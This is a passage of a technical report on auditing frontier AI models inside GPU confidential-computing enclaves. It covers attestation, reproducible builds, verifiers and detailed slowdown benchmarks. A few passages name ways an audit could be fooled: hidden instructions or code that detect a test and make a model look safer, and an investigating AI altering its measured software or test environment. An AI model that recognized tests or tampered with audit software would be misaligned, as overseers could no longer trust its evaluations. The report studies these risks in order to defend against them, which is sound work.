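The hardware's launch measurement covers the software that starts the VM. The 750 gigabytes of weights are loaded later, so software that the hardware has already measured must hash them during loading. That software can then compare the hash with a value the developer committed to beforehand, or add it to one of the CPU's registers for measurements made after launch.

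Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme could give two different models the same hash even if the hash function has no flaw. This could happen if the scheme doesn't specify the order of the weights, perhaps to hide the model's architecture. Hashing the weights before they are rounded causes another problem. In the running example, the model fits only at one byte per weight. If the developer supplies two-byte weights and the loader rounds them, a hash of the original files does not identify the model the GPUs run. The measurement would also have to cover the rounding code and its settings, or the loader would have to hash the rounded weights.

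Settings matter as much as files. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed that incomplete measurements are a source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags, environment variables and startup arguments can all change what a program does. For a language model, so can the system prompt, the filters around the model and the rule for choosing each token. An overseer who verifies the weights but not these settings might test a model that receives a hidden instruction to behave well.

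The agent needs to be identified in the same way. Before the session starts, the enclave can hash the agent's model weights, its instructions, the program that runs it and the tools it may use. If the overseer commits to a fixed set of prompts in advance, it should add a secret random value before hashing them. Otherwise, the developer could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash.

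An investigating agent's later prompts don't exist at launch, so the enclave has to record them as they occur. A running hash works here too:

L_n = H(L_(n−1) ‖ e_n)

where e_n is the nth entry in the log: a prompt, an answer, a tool call or new code. At the end, the enclave can put the last value into the free field of a closing quote. The log itself can stay secret, but neither party can later delete an awkward exchange without changing the hash. Such a log shows what the agent did, though it can't show that the steps were permitted. The measured software has to enforce the limits as the agent works.

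### Reproducible builds

The parties review source code, but the hardware measures the compiled program. If compiling the same source twice gives slightly different files, the overseer cannot tell whether a hash belongs to the code it read. A reproducible build fixes every input, including the compiler and libraries, so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. Trask and colleagues point out that the parties can then delegate the rebuilding, because only one honest person needs to rebuild the program and publish a mismatch to expose a substitution.

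Few existing services meet this standard. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software images of its private AI service but only part of the source and build process, so an outsider can identify what runs but cannot rebuild it. Google and Anthropic had published neither source code nor compiled programs for their designs. The Gemini evaluation also used operating-system builds that outsiders can't reproduce.

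Gloria Z notes that when an exact rebuild is impossible, a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions can compile the program and sign a statement linking it to its source. The parties could also run the compiler in a separate enclave and have that enclave attest to the source and the result. Either way, they must trust a particular builder instead of relying on a check that anyone can repeat. This seems acceptable for an ordinary library, but less so for the program that controls what may leave the enclave.

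The lowest layers, such as the CPU's microcode and the GPU's firmware, stay closed in any case. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that every customer's CPU runs the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim.

### Code that one side keeps secret

Reproducible builds help only if both parties can read the source, and a developer may consider its inference code a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose that each party redact the sensitive parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden code calls only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic from an open-source AI library, and no functions that use the network. Since the hidden code cannot send data out, the overseer can accept it without seeing the developer's methods. The overseer can redact its scoring code in the same way.

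The approach protects secrecy better than it protects the audit's validity. Hidden code could use arithmetic alone to recognize a test and change the answer, making a model look safer without calling a forbidden function. The approved list also works only for code made of public building blocks. Google's software for Gemini included proprietary functions, and the evaluator accepted some code that nobody had inspected or restricted.

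A reviewer whom both parties trust could read the hidden code under a confidentiality agreement and sign its hash. This brings back the trusted third party that the enclave was supposed to replace, but with a narrower job, since the reviewer never needs the weights or the tests. Such a reviewer is probably necessary for the code around a frontier model. The overseer can also compare the enclave's answers to harmless prompts with the public service's answers, but matching answers would not rule out code that reacts only to tests.

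### Changes after launch

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. If an attacker later takes over the VM's operating system, they can replace programs, libraries or settings without changing the launch measurement. The investigating agent runs new code, so it could also make such changes.

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own weights or test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. Current hardware doesn't do this by itself. The CPU measures the VM's contents at launch, and the registers for later measurements change only when software adds an entry. A second attestation quote after an attack could therefore contain the same measurements as the first. Repeated attestation can still detect a restart or a changed GPU configuration, but it does not rescan the VM's memory.

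Designers therefore limit what can change. *OpenPcc* removes remote logins, command shells and package managers from its image. According to Gloria Z, Tinfoil measures a small boot program and a configuration file at launch. The boot program enforces the configuration, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. For an audit, the agent's code could run in a restricted area where it could not alter the measured software, and the log could record every addition. The guarantee would then depend on that restriction holding against a capable and possibly uncooperative AI.

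Researchers are also trying to attest what a program does as it runs. *WarpGuard* (2026) works toward control-flow attestation for CPUs and GPUs together, which would provide evidence of the path a program takes through its instructions. Unlike a launch measurement, this evidence could reveal an attack that diverts a valid program to unintended steps.

### Who checks the evidence

The easiest way to check the evidence is to use a service run by the chip makers. Intel checks the CPU's quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and returns one signed token with both results. CENSUS, a security company, used the two companies' services to examine a Google Cloud machine with TDX and an H100. A party that relies on these chips already trusts Intel and NVIDIA to certify the keys, so using their services requires only moderately more trust. But the companies can make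 errors or apply a lenient policy, and they learn which machines someone is checking and when. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel returns no token and the audit cannot start.

A cloud provider's service suits customers who already trust the provider. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Google's service only if the customer's trust model allows it, and limits it to VMs on AMD's SEV technology. In an audit, the provider may be the operator that the evidence is supposed to constrain, as in the Gemini evaluation, where Google's service verified and signed the attestation for a test of Google's own model.

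Each party can instead run its own verifier. Google Cloud explains how to generate a nonce, collect the GPU's evidence in the VM and verify it as a separate step. An overseer can run that verification on its own computer, apply its own policy and keep the raw evidence in case someone later finds a flaw in a firmware version. The "local" verification described in the vendors' documentation can be weaker, because the tool may run inside the VM it is checking. NVIDIA tells users of Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker, to install it in a trusted environment, but the default setup still sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service.

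Even a self-run verifier depends partly on the vendor. Intel notes that its local option for GPUs still obtains reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. A party can save the reference values beforehand, but it has to query NVIDIA to learn of newly revoked keys. In the running example, the developer and overseer should each run a verifier and use the vendors' services as a source of data. This takes some engineering work, but neither has to accept a verdict from the other or from the operator.

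### What a valid attestation proves

Even a complete chain describes only one session on one machine. Gloria Z points out that the same server's hypervisor could start a second VM with a different model, and neither VM would detect the other. The hash of the audited weights doesn't show which model the developer offers to the public. If the public service also ran in enclaves, the overseer could compare hashes, but they would match only if the developer used the same weights in the same numerical format.

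The table applies when each party has checked all the evidence above and the chip makers' keys are still secret. An attacker who obtains one of these keys can forge reports.

| Subject | What a valid attestation proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Keys certified by Intel or AMD and by NVIDIA signed the reports | That the chip designs have no flaws, or that nobody has tampered with the server |
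| GPUs and switches | Their firmware and settings match accepted values | That the firmware is secure |
| CPU–GPU link | The VM's software collected these GPU reports for this session | That the link is genuine, if the VM's software is faulty |
| Audit software | The compiled program matches the one both parties approved | That the code is sound, or that the reviewers understood it |
| Audited model | The loaded weights have the agreed hash | That the developer deploys this model, or that hidden code leaves its answers unchanged |
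| Agent | It started with the agreed model, instructions and tools | That it investigated thoroughly or drew the right conclusions |
| Later steps | The log is complete, if the measured software recorded every step | That no attack changed the software after launch |
| Secrecy | Each party's key went only to the approved enclave | That nothing leaks through answers, timing or traffic |
| Other activity | Nothing beyond this enclave | That the server or the developer runs no other models |

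## What confidential mode costs in speed on one GPU

Confidential mode slows traffic between the CPU and the GPU for as long as an audit runs, whereas attestation happens only a few times. It barely slows the GPU's own calculations, so a program's slowdown depends mostly on how often the two chips communicate. Published speed losses for a single GPU range from about 1% to almost 50%, and much of that range comes from differences in the software that runs the model.

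### Where the time goes

The CPU submits work to the GPU in pieces called kernels, such as one matrix multiplication. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog of the University of Virginia separately timed running kernels, submitting them and copying data for a range of programs on an H100. With confidential mode on, the kernels took only 0.48% longer to run. Submitting a kernel took 1.42 times as long on average, and copying data took 5.8 times as long.

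Yin and Wang found the same pattern on a B300. Confidential mode barely slowed their matrix multiplications, but copies from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. But a test that mainly read and wrote the GPU's own memory also lost about 9% of its speed, which is hard to explain if the GPU leaves that memory unencrypted.

Copies are slower because of the second encryption and the staging buffer. Submissions are slower partly because communicating with anything outside a confidential VM takes more work. When Yang and colleagues traced one submission, they found extra operations that set up a staging buffer and converted private memory into shared memory. These operations need help from the hypervisor, and each request has to pass through Intel's security module.

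Kernels generally run at normal speed in confidential mode, with one large exception. CUDA's unified memory lets a kernel fetch data from the CPU's memory while it runs, and confidential mode requires each fetch to be encrypted. Kernels that used this feature ran 189 times slower on average. Audit software should therefore copy its data to the GPU before running a kernel.

### Twelve microseconds per submission

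Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much time confidential mode adds to each submission. They work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They ran every workload twice on the same B200 server, with the same disks, model files and GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the type of VM. They also rebooted between runs, because a GPU can stay in a bad state after earlier work. Before they did this, one test showed a 16% loss where a clean run showed 2%.

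Their smallest test used no language model at all. A program submitted kernels and measured the time for each one, which rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds (µs), an increase of about 12 µs. Waiting for the GPU to finish took no longer than before. This gives a simple rule:

added time per step = submissions per step × 12 µs

A step here is one round of decode, in which the model writes one token for every conversation it is handling. Asad and Grunseid applied the rule to Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, running eight conversations in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Without protection, the model wrote 1,772 tokens per second, so a step took about 4.5 milliseconds (ms). With about 185 submissions per step, the rule predicts an addition of

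185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

With confidential mode on, the measured step took 6.8 ms instead of 4.5 ms. An investigating agent would wait 6.8 seconds instead of 4.5 for a 1,000-token answer. This is about 50% more time per token, or about 33% less throughput, and published studies use both measures.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and Grunseid support the figure of 185 partly by dividing the measured delay by 12 µs. In another of their tests, about 181 submissions added 3.7 ms, or roughly 20 µs each. When they grouped all eight GPUs, each submission added about 31 µs. They advise treating 12 µs as a minimum.

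In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured an increase in the time per submission from 7.4 to 26 µs on B300s. Both work at Tinfoil, which sells AI services that run in enclaves. On the older H200, the time only about doubled, so applying the 12 µs figure to the running example would require a new measurement. The cause of the delay is unsettled. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the encrypted command channel between the driver and the GPU, while Verma and Drean found that most of it came from setup work before the encryption.

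### CUDA graphs and eager mode

Given this rule, the obvious remedy is to submit work less often. In eager mode, software submits every operation separately. With a CUDA graph, it records a fixed sequence of operations once, then replays it all with a single submission. Long sequences take little longer to launch than short ones. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) reports that, with a recent version of CUDA, launching a graph took 1.9 µs for one kernel and 5.9 µs for 2,000.

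Asad and Grunseid tested the remedy on a synthetic program that imitates the decode step of a 36-layer model:

| How the CPU drives the GPU | Normal step | Confidential step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode, about 181 submissions | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41× |
| One CUDA graph for the whole step | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04× |

Without confidential mode, the graph saved only about 5%. A developer who tuned this program on ordinary hardware would have had little reason to use a graph, and the slowdown in an enclave would have surprised them.

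Real serving software rarely captures a whole step. vLLM splits the recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, so it still made about 185 submissions. When Asad and Grunseid switched the graphs off completely, Qwen3.5-9B ran at 246 tokens per second without protection and 127 with it. If submissions caused the whole difference, each step would need about 2,500 of them. Verma and Drean likewise found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's slowdown. White-box audits are especially prone to this slowdown because interpretability tools can force a program into eager mode.

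### A small copy that holds up the next step

In confidential mode, a program can use graphs throughout decode and still lose a third of its speed. At the end of each step, the GPU sends the newly generated tokens, a tiny amount of data, back to the CPU. Ordinarily, the serving software requests this copy and immediately starts preparing the next step, so the GPU never has to wait. In confidential mode, the same request blocks the software until the data has gone through the staging buffer, so the GPU finishes its step and sits idle until the software submits the next one.

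Asad and Grunseid measured this effect with Qwen3-8B on SGLang, another serving program. With 16 to 64 requests at once, the unpatched software lost 34 to 39% of its throughput. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and it drew less power. They also tested a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model whose design prevents SGLang from overlapping the steps even outside confidential mode, and its throughput fell by only 1.7 to 2.8%.

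The main patch gives the copy to a separate worker thread, which waits in place of the thread that prepares the next step. Another patch stops the software from requesting pinned memory, which is CPU memory locked in place so that the GPU can read it directly. Confidential mode prevents that direct access, and Verma and Drean found that using pinned memory, normally faster, had become slower than using ordinary memory. A third patch replaces a broken timing function that the software uses to choose the fastest version of each kernel.

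With these patches, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% of its speed at 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. This is not quite a fair comparison with the unpatched result, which came from an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model calculates for longer in each step, so a fixed delay slows it proportionally less. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the worker thread cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as without confidential mode. So the patch, rather than the larger model, probably accounts for most of the recovery.

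NVIDIA's improvements to SGLang include the same worker thread. With these improvements, NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on a 397-billion-parameter model, which is too large for one GPU. As of June 2026, serving programs did not yet include the change by default. The parties to an audit therefore need to check which version of the serving program they have approved, as well as which GPU they have rented.

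### The serialized bridge

Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, another company that sells confidential computing, offer a broader explanation of these losses. Modern serving software is designed to send many small copies at once and continue working while they travel. In confidential mode, copies between the confidential VM and the GPU have to go one after another, so Yin and Wang call this route a serialized bridge.

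In a test with copies of only 32 bytes from a B300 to the CPU, spreading the copies over 16 parallel streams reduced the average time from 17 to 13 µs without confidential mode. In confidential mode, the average was 40 µs with one stream and 39 µs with 16. The extra streams did not help because they share the same few secure channels. Opening extra CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions with the GPU, did increase the speed because each context has its own channels.

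Each crossing also adds a fixed delay, which Yin and Wang estimate at about 330 µs. They inferred this from timings inside the VM and did not trace the driver. The estimate cannot apply to every copy, since their 32-byte copies took about 40 µs. It seems to apply to a kind of copy that vLLM makes often, in which the program allocates new memory each time.

Those copies account for nearly all of the slowdown in Yin and Wang's most detailed test. A B300 ran Qwen3.6-27B in vLLM with 128 requests at once, and confidential mode cut its throughput by 26%. Yin and Wang found 1,138 calls that each set aside memory and copied a small amount of data to the GPU. Confidential mode raised the average time per call from 32 to 1,389 µs, which added 1.545 seconds of the 1.561-second delay.

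Yin and Wang tested eager mode too, and it slowed the confidential and normal runs equally. They concluded that submissions were not to blame, which conflicts with Asad and Grunseid's account. The results probably differ because the workloads did. The CPU can submit kernels ahead of time, and Yang and colleagues showed that slower submissions do little harm if the GPU already has enough work to do. Yin and Wang's steps normally took 21.5 ms, long enough to hide 2 or 3 ms of submissions, while Asad and Grunseid's took only 4.5 ms. Even in the shorter steps, some of the 2.3 ms delay may have come from blocking copies, because vLLM makes them in both cases. The 12 µs rule is therefore most useful for short steps and eager mode, and it should not be the only explanation an auditor considers.

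The bridge theory leads to two fixes. The first is a setting that stops vLLM from trying to overlap one step's copies with the next step's preparation:

| Qwen3.6-27B on a B300, 128 requests at once | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Normal mode, overlap on | 4,522 |
| Confidential mode, overlap on (the default) | 3,550 |
| Confidential mode, overlap off | 4,104 |
| Normal mode, overlap off | 4,153 |

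Turning off overlap in confidential mode recovered 57% of the lost speed. The rest of the loss remains because normal mode still benefits from overlap. With overlap off in both modes, confidential mode was only about 1% slower.

The second fix is a patch of about 30 lines that uses a worker thread, as in SGLang. With 512 requests at once, it raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap. Yin and Wang say it closed up to 92%, but that figure is the share of normal throughput that the patched program reached. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test.

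The bridge works much the same way on an H200, the GPU in the running example. Confidential mode cut copy speed from 55.3 to 10.0 gigabytes per second. In vLLM, Qwen3.6-27B lost 11% of its speed with overlap on, and turning overlap off made almost no difference. The worker-thread patch raised throughput by 6 to 7%. Newer GPUs lose a larger share of their speed because they finish the calculations sooner while the delay on the bridge stays the same. Yin and Wang also saw this within the Blackwell generation, where one workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the faster B300.

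A model's weights must also cross the bridge when the model is loaded. On the B300, vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model in confidential mode. A loader that spread the work over eight contexts, prepared in advance, took 8.4 seconds. At the slower rate, one process would need about an hour to load the running example's 750 gigabytes. A fast loader is therefore worth having if the auditors must restart the VM to get new encryption keys, since they must then reload the model.

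Long sessions can have the same problem. If the GPU's memory fills, serving software may move part of the key-value cache to the CPU and bring it back later. In one such test on the B300, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 ms. Turning overlap off cut it to 413 ms. An agent that returns to earlier conversations would benefit from this setting, or from enough spare GPU memory to avoid moving the cache.

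### Results from H100 and H200 users

Three further studies indicate how much speed users lose on Hopper GPUs without special tuning. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, part of Mozilla, rented an H100 from Google Cloud. They sent 10 requests per second to Mistral-7B and 5 per second to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral and 17.5% for Qwen. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential throughput instead of the normal throughput.

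They then kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever another finished. Mistral-7B leveled off at around 80 to 100 requests in both modes. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, at 32 requests instead of about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. The wait was longer because the confidential machine was full and new requests had to queue, not because each calculation was seven times slower. An agent that runs many tests in parallel could hit the same limit, and its operator might mistake the queue for a fault in the model.

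*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports much smaller losses of 4.4 to 7.5% for Llama 2 7B in vLLM, on H100s rented from Microsoft Azure. The losses shrank as the prompts and batches grew. Intel partly supported the work. The two modes ran on different types of rented machine, so the comparison is less controlled than Asad and Grunseid's.

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses on an H200. The researchers, from TU Dresden and two companies, Scontain and STACKIT, were testing their own confidential computing platform. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on an early 2025 version of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software. The time between tokens rose by 74% with one request at a time and by 35% with 64 concurrent requests, equivalent to throughput losses of about 42% and 26%. Almost all of the loss came from the underlying confidential mode rather than their platform.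 Verma and Drean measured an 8% loss for the same model on an H200. Different software is a likely reason for the difference, though Verma and Drean do not give the full settings for their test.

### Why published figures range from 1% to almost 50%

The table expresses every loss as a share of normal throughput, which makes some numbers different from those in the original papers.

| GPU | Model | Software | Load | Throughput lost | Measured by |
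|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2 7B | vLLM 0.8.5 | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| H100 | Mistral-7B | Not stated | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues, Mozilla |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not stated | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues, Mozilla |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | Batches of 1–64 | About 26–42% | Schambach and colleagues, TU Dresden, Scontain and STACKIT |
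| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.3 70B | Not stated | Not stated | 8%; 1% | Verma and Drean, Tinfoil |
| H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM 0.22.1, overlap on | Same type of test as on the B300 | 11% | Yin and Wang, Phala |
| B200 | Qwen3.5-9B | vLLM 0.22, partial graphs | 8 conversations | 33% | Asad and Grunseid, Confidential.ai |
| B200 | Qwen3.5-9B | vLLM 0.22, eager mode | 8 conversations | 48% | Asad and Grunseid, Confidential.ai |
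| B200 | Qwen3-8B | SGLang, unpatched | 16–64 at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid, Confidential.ai |
| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang, patched | 1–32 at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid, Confidential.ai |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B | vLLM, unpatched | 8 at once, short or long prompts | 22% or 11% | Verma and Drean, Tinfoil |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, overlap on | 128 at once | 21% | Yin and Wang, Phala |
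| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, overlap off | 128 at once | 9% | Yin and Wang, Phala |

Software explains the largest differences. Eager mode multiplies the submissions, and unpatched programs wait for copies that were meant to run in the background. Speculative decoding normally speeds a model up by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, but it also requires more exchanges between the CPU and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the slowdown on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

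The slowdown also depends on the amount of calculation in each step. Larger batches, longer prompts and larger models keep the GPU busy for longer, so a fixed delay takes up a smaller share of the time. A mixture-of-experts model loses more speed than its total size suggests, because it uses only some of its weights for each token. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured losses of 25 to 28% for two such models and 13 to 14% for two models that use all their weights. An agent that sends one request at a time also loses more speed, because the delay isn't spread across other requests.

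Some benchmarks show little slowdown because they do not run the machine at full load. Yin and Wang sent GPT-OSS-120B only 1.19 requests per second, and throughput fell by just 1.1% in confidential mode because the GPU had enough spare time to catch up between requests. Such a result may be accurate for a lightly used service, but it is little help in estimating how long a busy agent would wait.

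All the Blackwell results come from NVIDIA or from companies that sell services based on its confidential mode, all of which benefit if customers believe the slowdown is small. They have still published some very poor results for standard software, which makes it less likely that they are hiding bad ones. Their best results deserve more caution because they depend on patches and settings that the same companies chose. An independent test of the patched software on Blackwell would be valuable, especially with one request at a time.

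Companies also still quote a loss of "under 5%", a figure that dates from 2023. NVIDIA first offered the H100's confidential mode to selected users that year, according to its *Confidential Compute* page. Phala's *Confidential LLMs* advertises less than 5% for both the H100 and H200, although Yin and Wang, at the same company, measured 11% on an H200. Suitable software and enough work per step can keep the loss under 5%, but an overseer should not use that figure to plan an audit. A short trial with the actual model, software and agent would give a much better estimate.

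## Fitting a frontier model across many GPUs

No single data-center GPU can hold the running example's 750 billion parameters, so an audit of that model uses several GPUs and the links between them. Confidential mode encrypts those links on only some GPU generations, and it works much less smoothly when a model needs more than one server.

### Memory for the weights and everything else

The GPUs need to hold roughly

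M = P × b + C + W + A

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, C the key-value cache, W the activations that white-box tools capture, and A the agent's own model. Developers commonly train with two bytes per parameter, then round the weights to one byte or half a byte to serve the model more cheaply.

Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 183 usable gigabytes per GPU with confidential mode on or off, or 1,464 for eight. Confidential mode reserves 0.7 gigabytes on each GPU, too little to affect the plan. NVIDIA has announced 288 gigabytes per GPU for Rubin, or about 20,700 for a rack of 72. The table shows how much memory remains after loading the weights of the running example and of a model with 3 trillion parameters.

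| Parameters | Bytes each | Weights | Left on eight H200s | Left on eight B200s | Left on a Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion | 2 | 1,500 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | 19,200 GB |
| 750 billion | 1 | 750 GB | 378 GB | 714 GB | 20,000 GB |
| 750 billion | ½ | 375 GB | 753 GB | 1,089 GB | 20,400 GB |
| 3 trillion | 2 | 6,000 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | 14,700 GB |
| 3 trillion | 1 | 3,000 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | 17,700 GB |
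| 3 trillion | ½ | 1,500 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | 19,200 GB |

Half-byte formats also store scaling factors, which increase the size by about a tenth. Even without them, the 1,500-gigabyte cases exceed the capacity of eight B200s by 36 gigabytes. They fit on eight B300s, where Yin and Wang observed the equivalent of about 287 gigabytes per GPU, or 2,290 in total. At one byte or more per parameter, the 3-trillion-parameter model does not fit on any eight-GPU server, including one with Rubin GPUs.

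The developer could round the weights further to save hardware, but the overseer would then test a slightly different model unless the public service uses the same rounding. The audit should therefore get enough GPUs to run the model in the format the public service uses. Open models are already close to the limit of an H200 server. Mistral Large 4 takes an eight-GPU server and over 1 terabyte of GPU memory, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026).

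The cache can take up much of the remaining space. For each token, a conventional model stores two lists of numbers (the keys and values) in every layer:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

An illustrative model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token. A conversation of 200,000 tokens therefore fills about 66 gigabytes, and the 378 gigabytes left on the H200s would hold five such conversations. Many recent models compress the cache and need much less.

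Captured activations can take more memory than the cache. If each of the 80 layers produces 6,144 two-byte numbers per token, saving all of them takes almost 1 megabyte per token, or 197 gigabytes for the same conversation. One such conversation and its 66-gigabyte cache would fit in the 378 gigabytes left on the H200s, but two would not. A white-box tool that follows several long conversations at once would have to save fewer layers or keep moving its data to the CPU. An agent with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take another 70 gigabytes plus its own cache. An agent as large as the audited model would need a separate server.

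### Loading 750 gigabytes

The weights have to cross the encrypted link between the CPU and the GPUs each time the enclave starts. On one H200, Yin and Wang measured 10 gigabytes per second for large transfers in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found about the same rate on a B200. They also give a figure of 3.5 gigabytes per second but don't explain the difference.

One CPU core does most of the encryption for each GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single core could encrypt up to 13.9 gigabytes per second, and adding threads slowed transfers from 10.2 gigabytes per second to 5.4 with 16 threads. Each GPU has its own secure session, so eight GPUs can receive data at once. Separate CUDA contexts also raise throughput, and with many processes Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second on one B300.

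These rates give a wide range of estimates for the running example:

| Method | Combined rate | Time for 750 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM loader, one process | 0.22 GB/s | 57 minutes |
| fastsafetensors, a faster open-source loader | 1.7 GB/s | 7 minutes |
| Yin and Wang's loader with prepared contexts | 7.6 GB/s | 99 seconds |
| Eight GPUs at once, 3.5 GB/s each | 28 GB/s | 27 seconds |
| Eight GPUs at once, 10 GB/s each | 80 GB/s | 9 seconds |

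The first three rows scale Yin and Wang's timings for a 59-gibibyte (63-gigabyte) model on one B300. The last two assume that the weights are already decrypted in the VM's memory, that the software divides them evenly, and that eight transfers don't slow one another down. A real audit would rarely meet all three conditions. A single fast disk reads perhaps 14 gigabytes per second, so just reading the weights from it would take 54 seconds, and data going from disk into a confidential VM passes through a separate staging buffer. The software also has to decrypt the developer's files and hash the weights for attestation.

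A few minutes is a reasonable target for a well-built loader, but a poor design can lose most of the speedup. Creating eight secure contexts took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9. A version of Yin and Wang's loader that created new contexts for every file took 254 seconds, only slightly faster than the standard loader's 287.

### Four ways to split a model

With tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer. Each multiplies the same activations by its own slice of the weights and gets a partial result. The GPUs then sum their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives each GPU the total. This usually happens twice per layer.

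If the result takes up S bytes and there are N GPUs, the standard ring method requires each GPU to send

2 × (N − 1) / N × S

The illustrative model has 160 of these exchanges per pass, and S is about 12 kilobytes for a single token. During decode, the GPUs exchange many small messages, so delay matters more than bandwidth. An 8,000-token prompt raises S to 98 megabytes. Each of eight GPUs then sends about 27 gigabytes during prefill, so bandwidth becomes important.

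Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to different GPUs. For the same 8,000-token prompt, 98 megabytes cross each boundary between GPUs once. But the GPUs take turns on any one request, so an agent waiting for a single answer doesn't get it any faster with more GPUs.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a third arrangement, expert parallelism. In each layer of these models, a small routing network picks a few of many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Expert parallelism distributes the experts among the GPUs, which send each token's activations to the chosen experts and collect the results. Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a complete copy of the model and its own share of the requests, so the copies don't need to communicate. The running example is too large for eight complete copies, but software can copy only the attention layers to each GPU and distribute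 the experts.

| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange when answering | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results, usually twice per layer | Large |
| Expert | Some experts from each layer | Activations, to the chosen experts and back | Moderate, often in small messages |
| Pipeline | A block of consecutive layers | Activations, once per boundary | Small |
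| Data | A copy of the model or of its attention layers | Nothing between complete copies | None |

### What NVLink encryption costs

The running example's H200s don't encrypt NVLink traffic, so they lose no bandwidth to encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the eight-GPU Hopper mode works only on air-cooled servers with four NVSwitch chips. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of Blackwell's NVLink encryption on four B200s. Transfers by the copy engines lost 11 to 12% of their bandwidth, and transfers by ordinary GPU programs lost 18%. For all-reduce and the similar exchange used with experts, Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss, but their measurements (185 to 156 and 149 to 130 gigabytes per second) imply losses of 16% and 13%.

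Small messages slowed down more in confidential mode. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Even so, tensor parallelism showed no measurable slowdown for a single user in Asad and Grunseid's test of MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. With one request at a time on eight B200s, the model wrote 173 tokens per second in normal mode and 177 in confidential mode, a difference within the noise. The extra delay would have slowed the model badly if it had applied to every exchange in a decode step, so the program's custom all-reduce evidently avoids most of it. The result is encouraging for agents that wait for each answer before choosing their next step.

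With 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, confidential mode reduced MiniMax's throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs and by 2.8% and 3.6% in two series of runs on eight. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so splitting this model across eight gained little speed, and it produced more traffic to encrypt. NVIDIA reported losses in a similar range, 1.0 to 7.5%, for a larger model on B300s. All these figures come from patched software that uses CUDA graphs.

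The loss is larger for short answers. On eight B200s, it was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Prefill causes most of the encrypted traffic, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the loss was 4.8% in another single run with 2,048-token answers and otherwise matching settings.

The effect of prompt length depends on how the software splits the model. Asad and Grunseid tested two models with 256-token answers:

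| Prompt length in tokens | MiniMax-M2.7, two-way tensor parallelism in attention | Qwen3.5-397B, no tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% lost | 11.1% lost |
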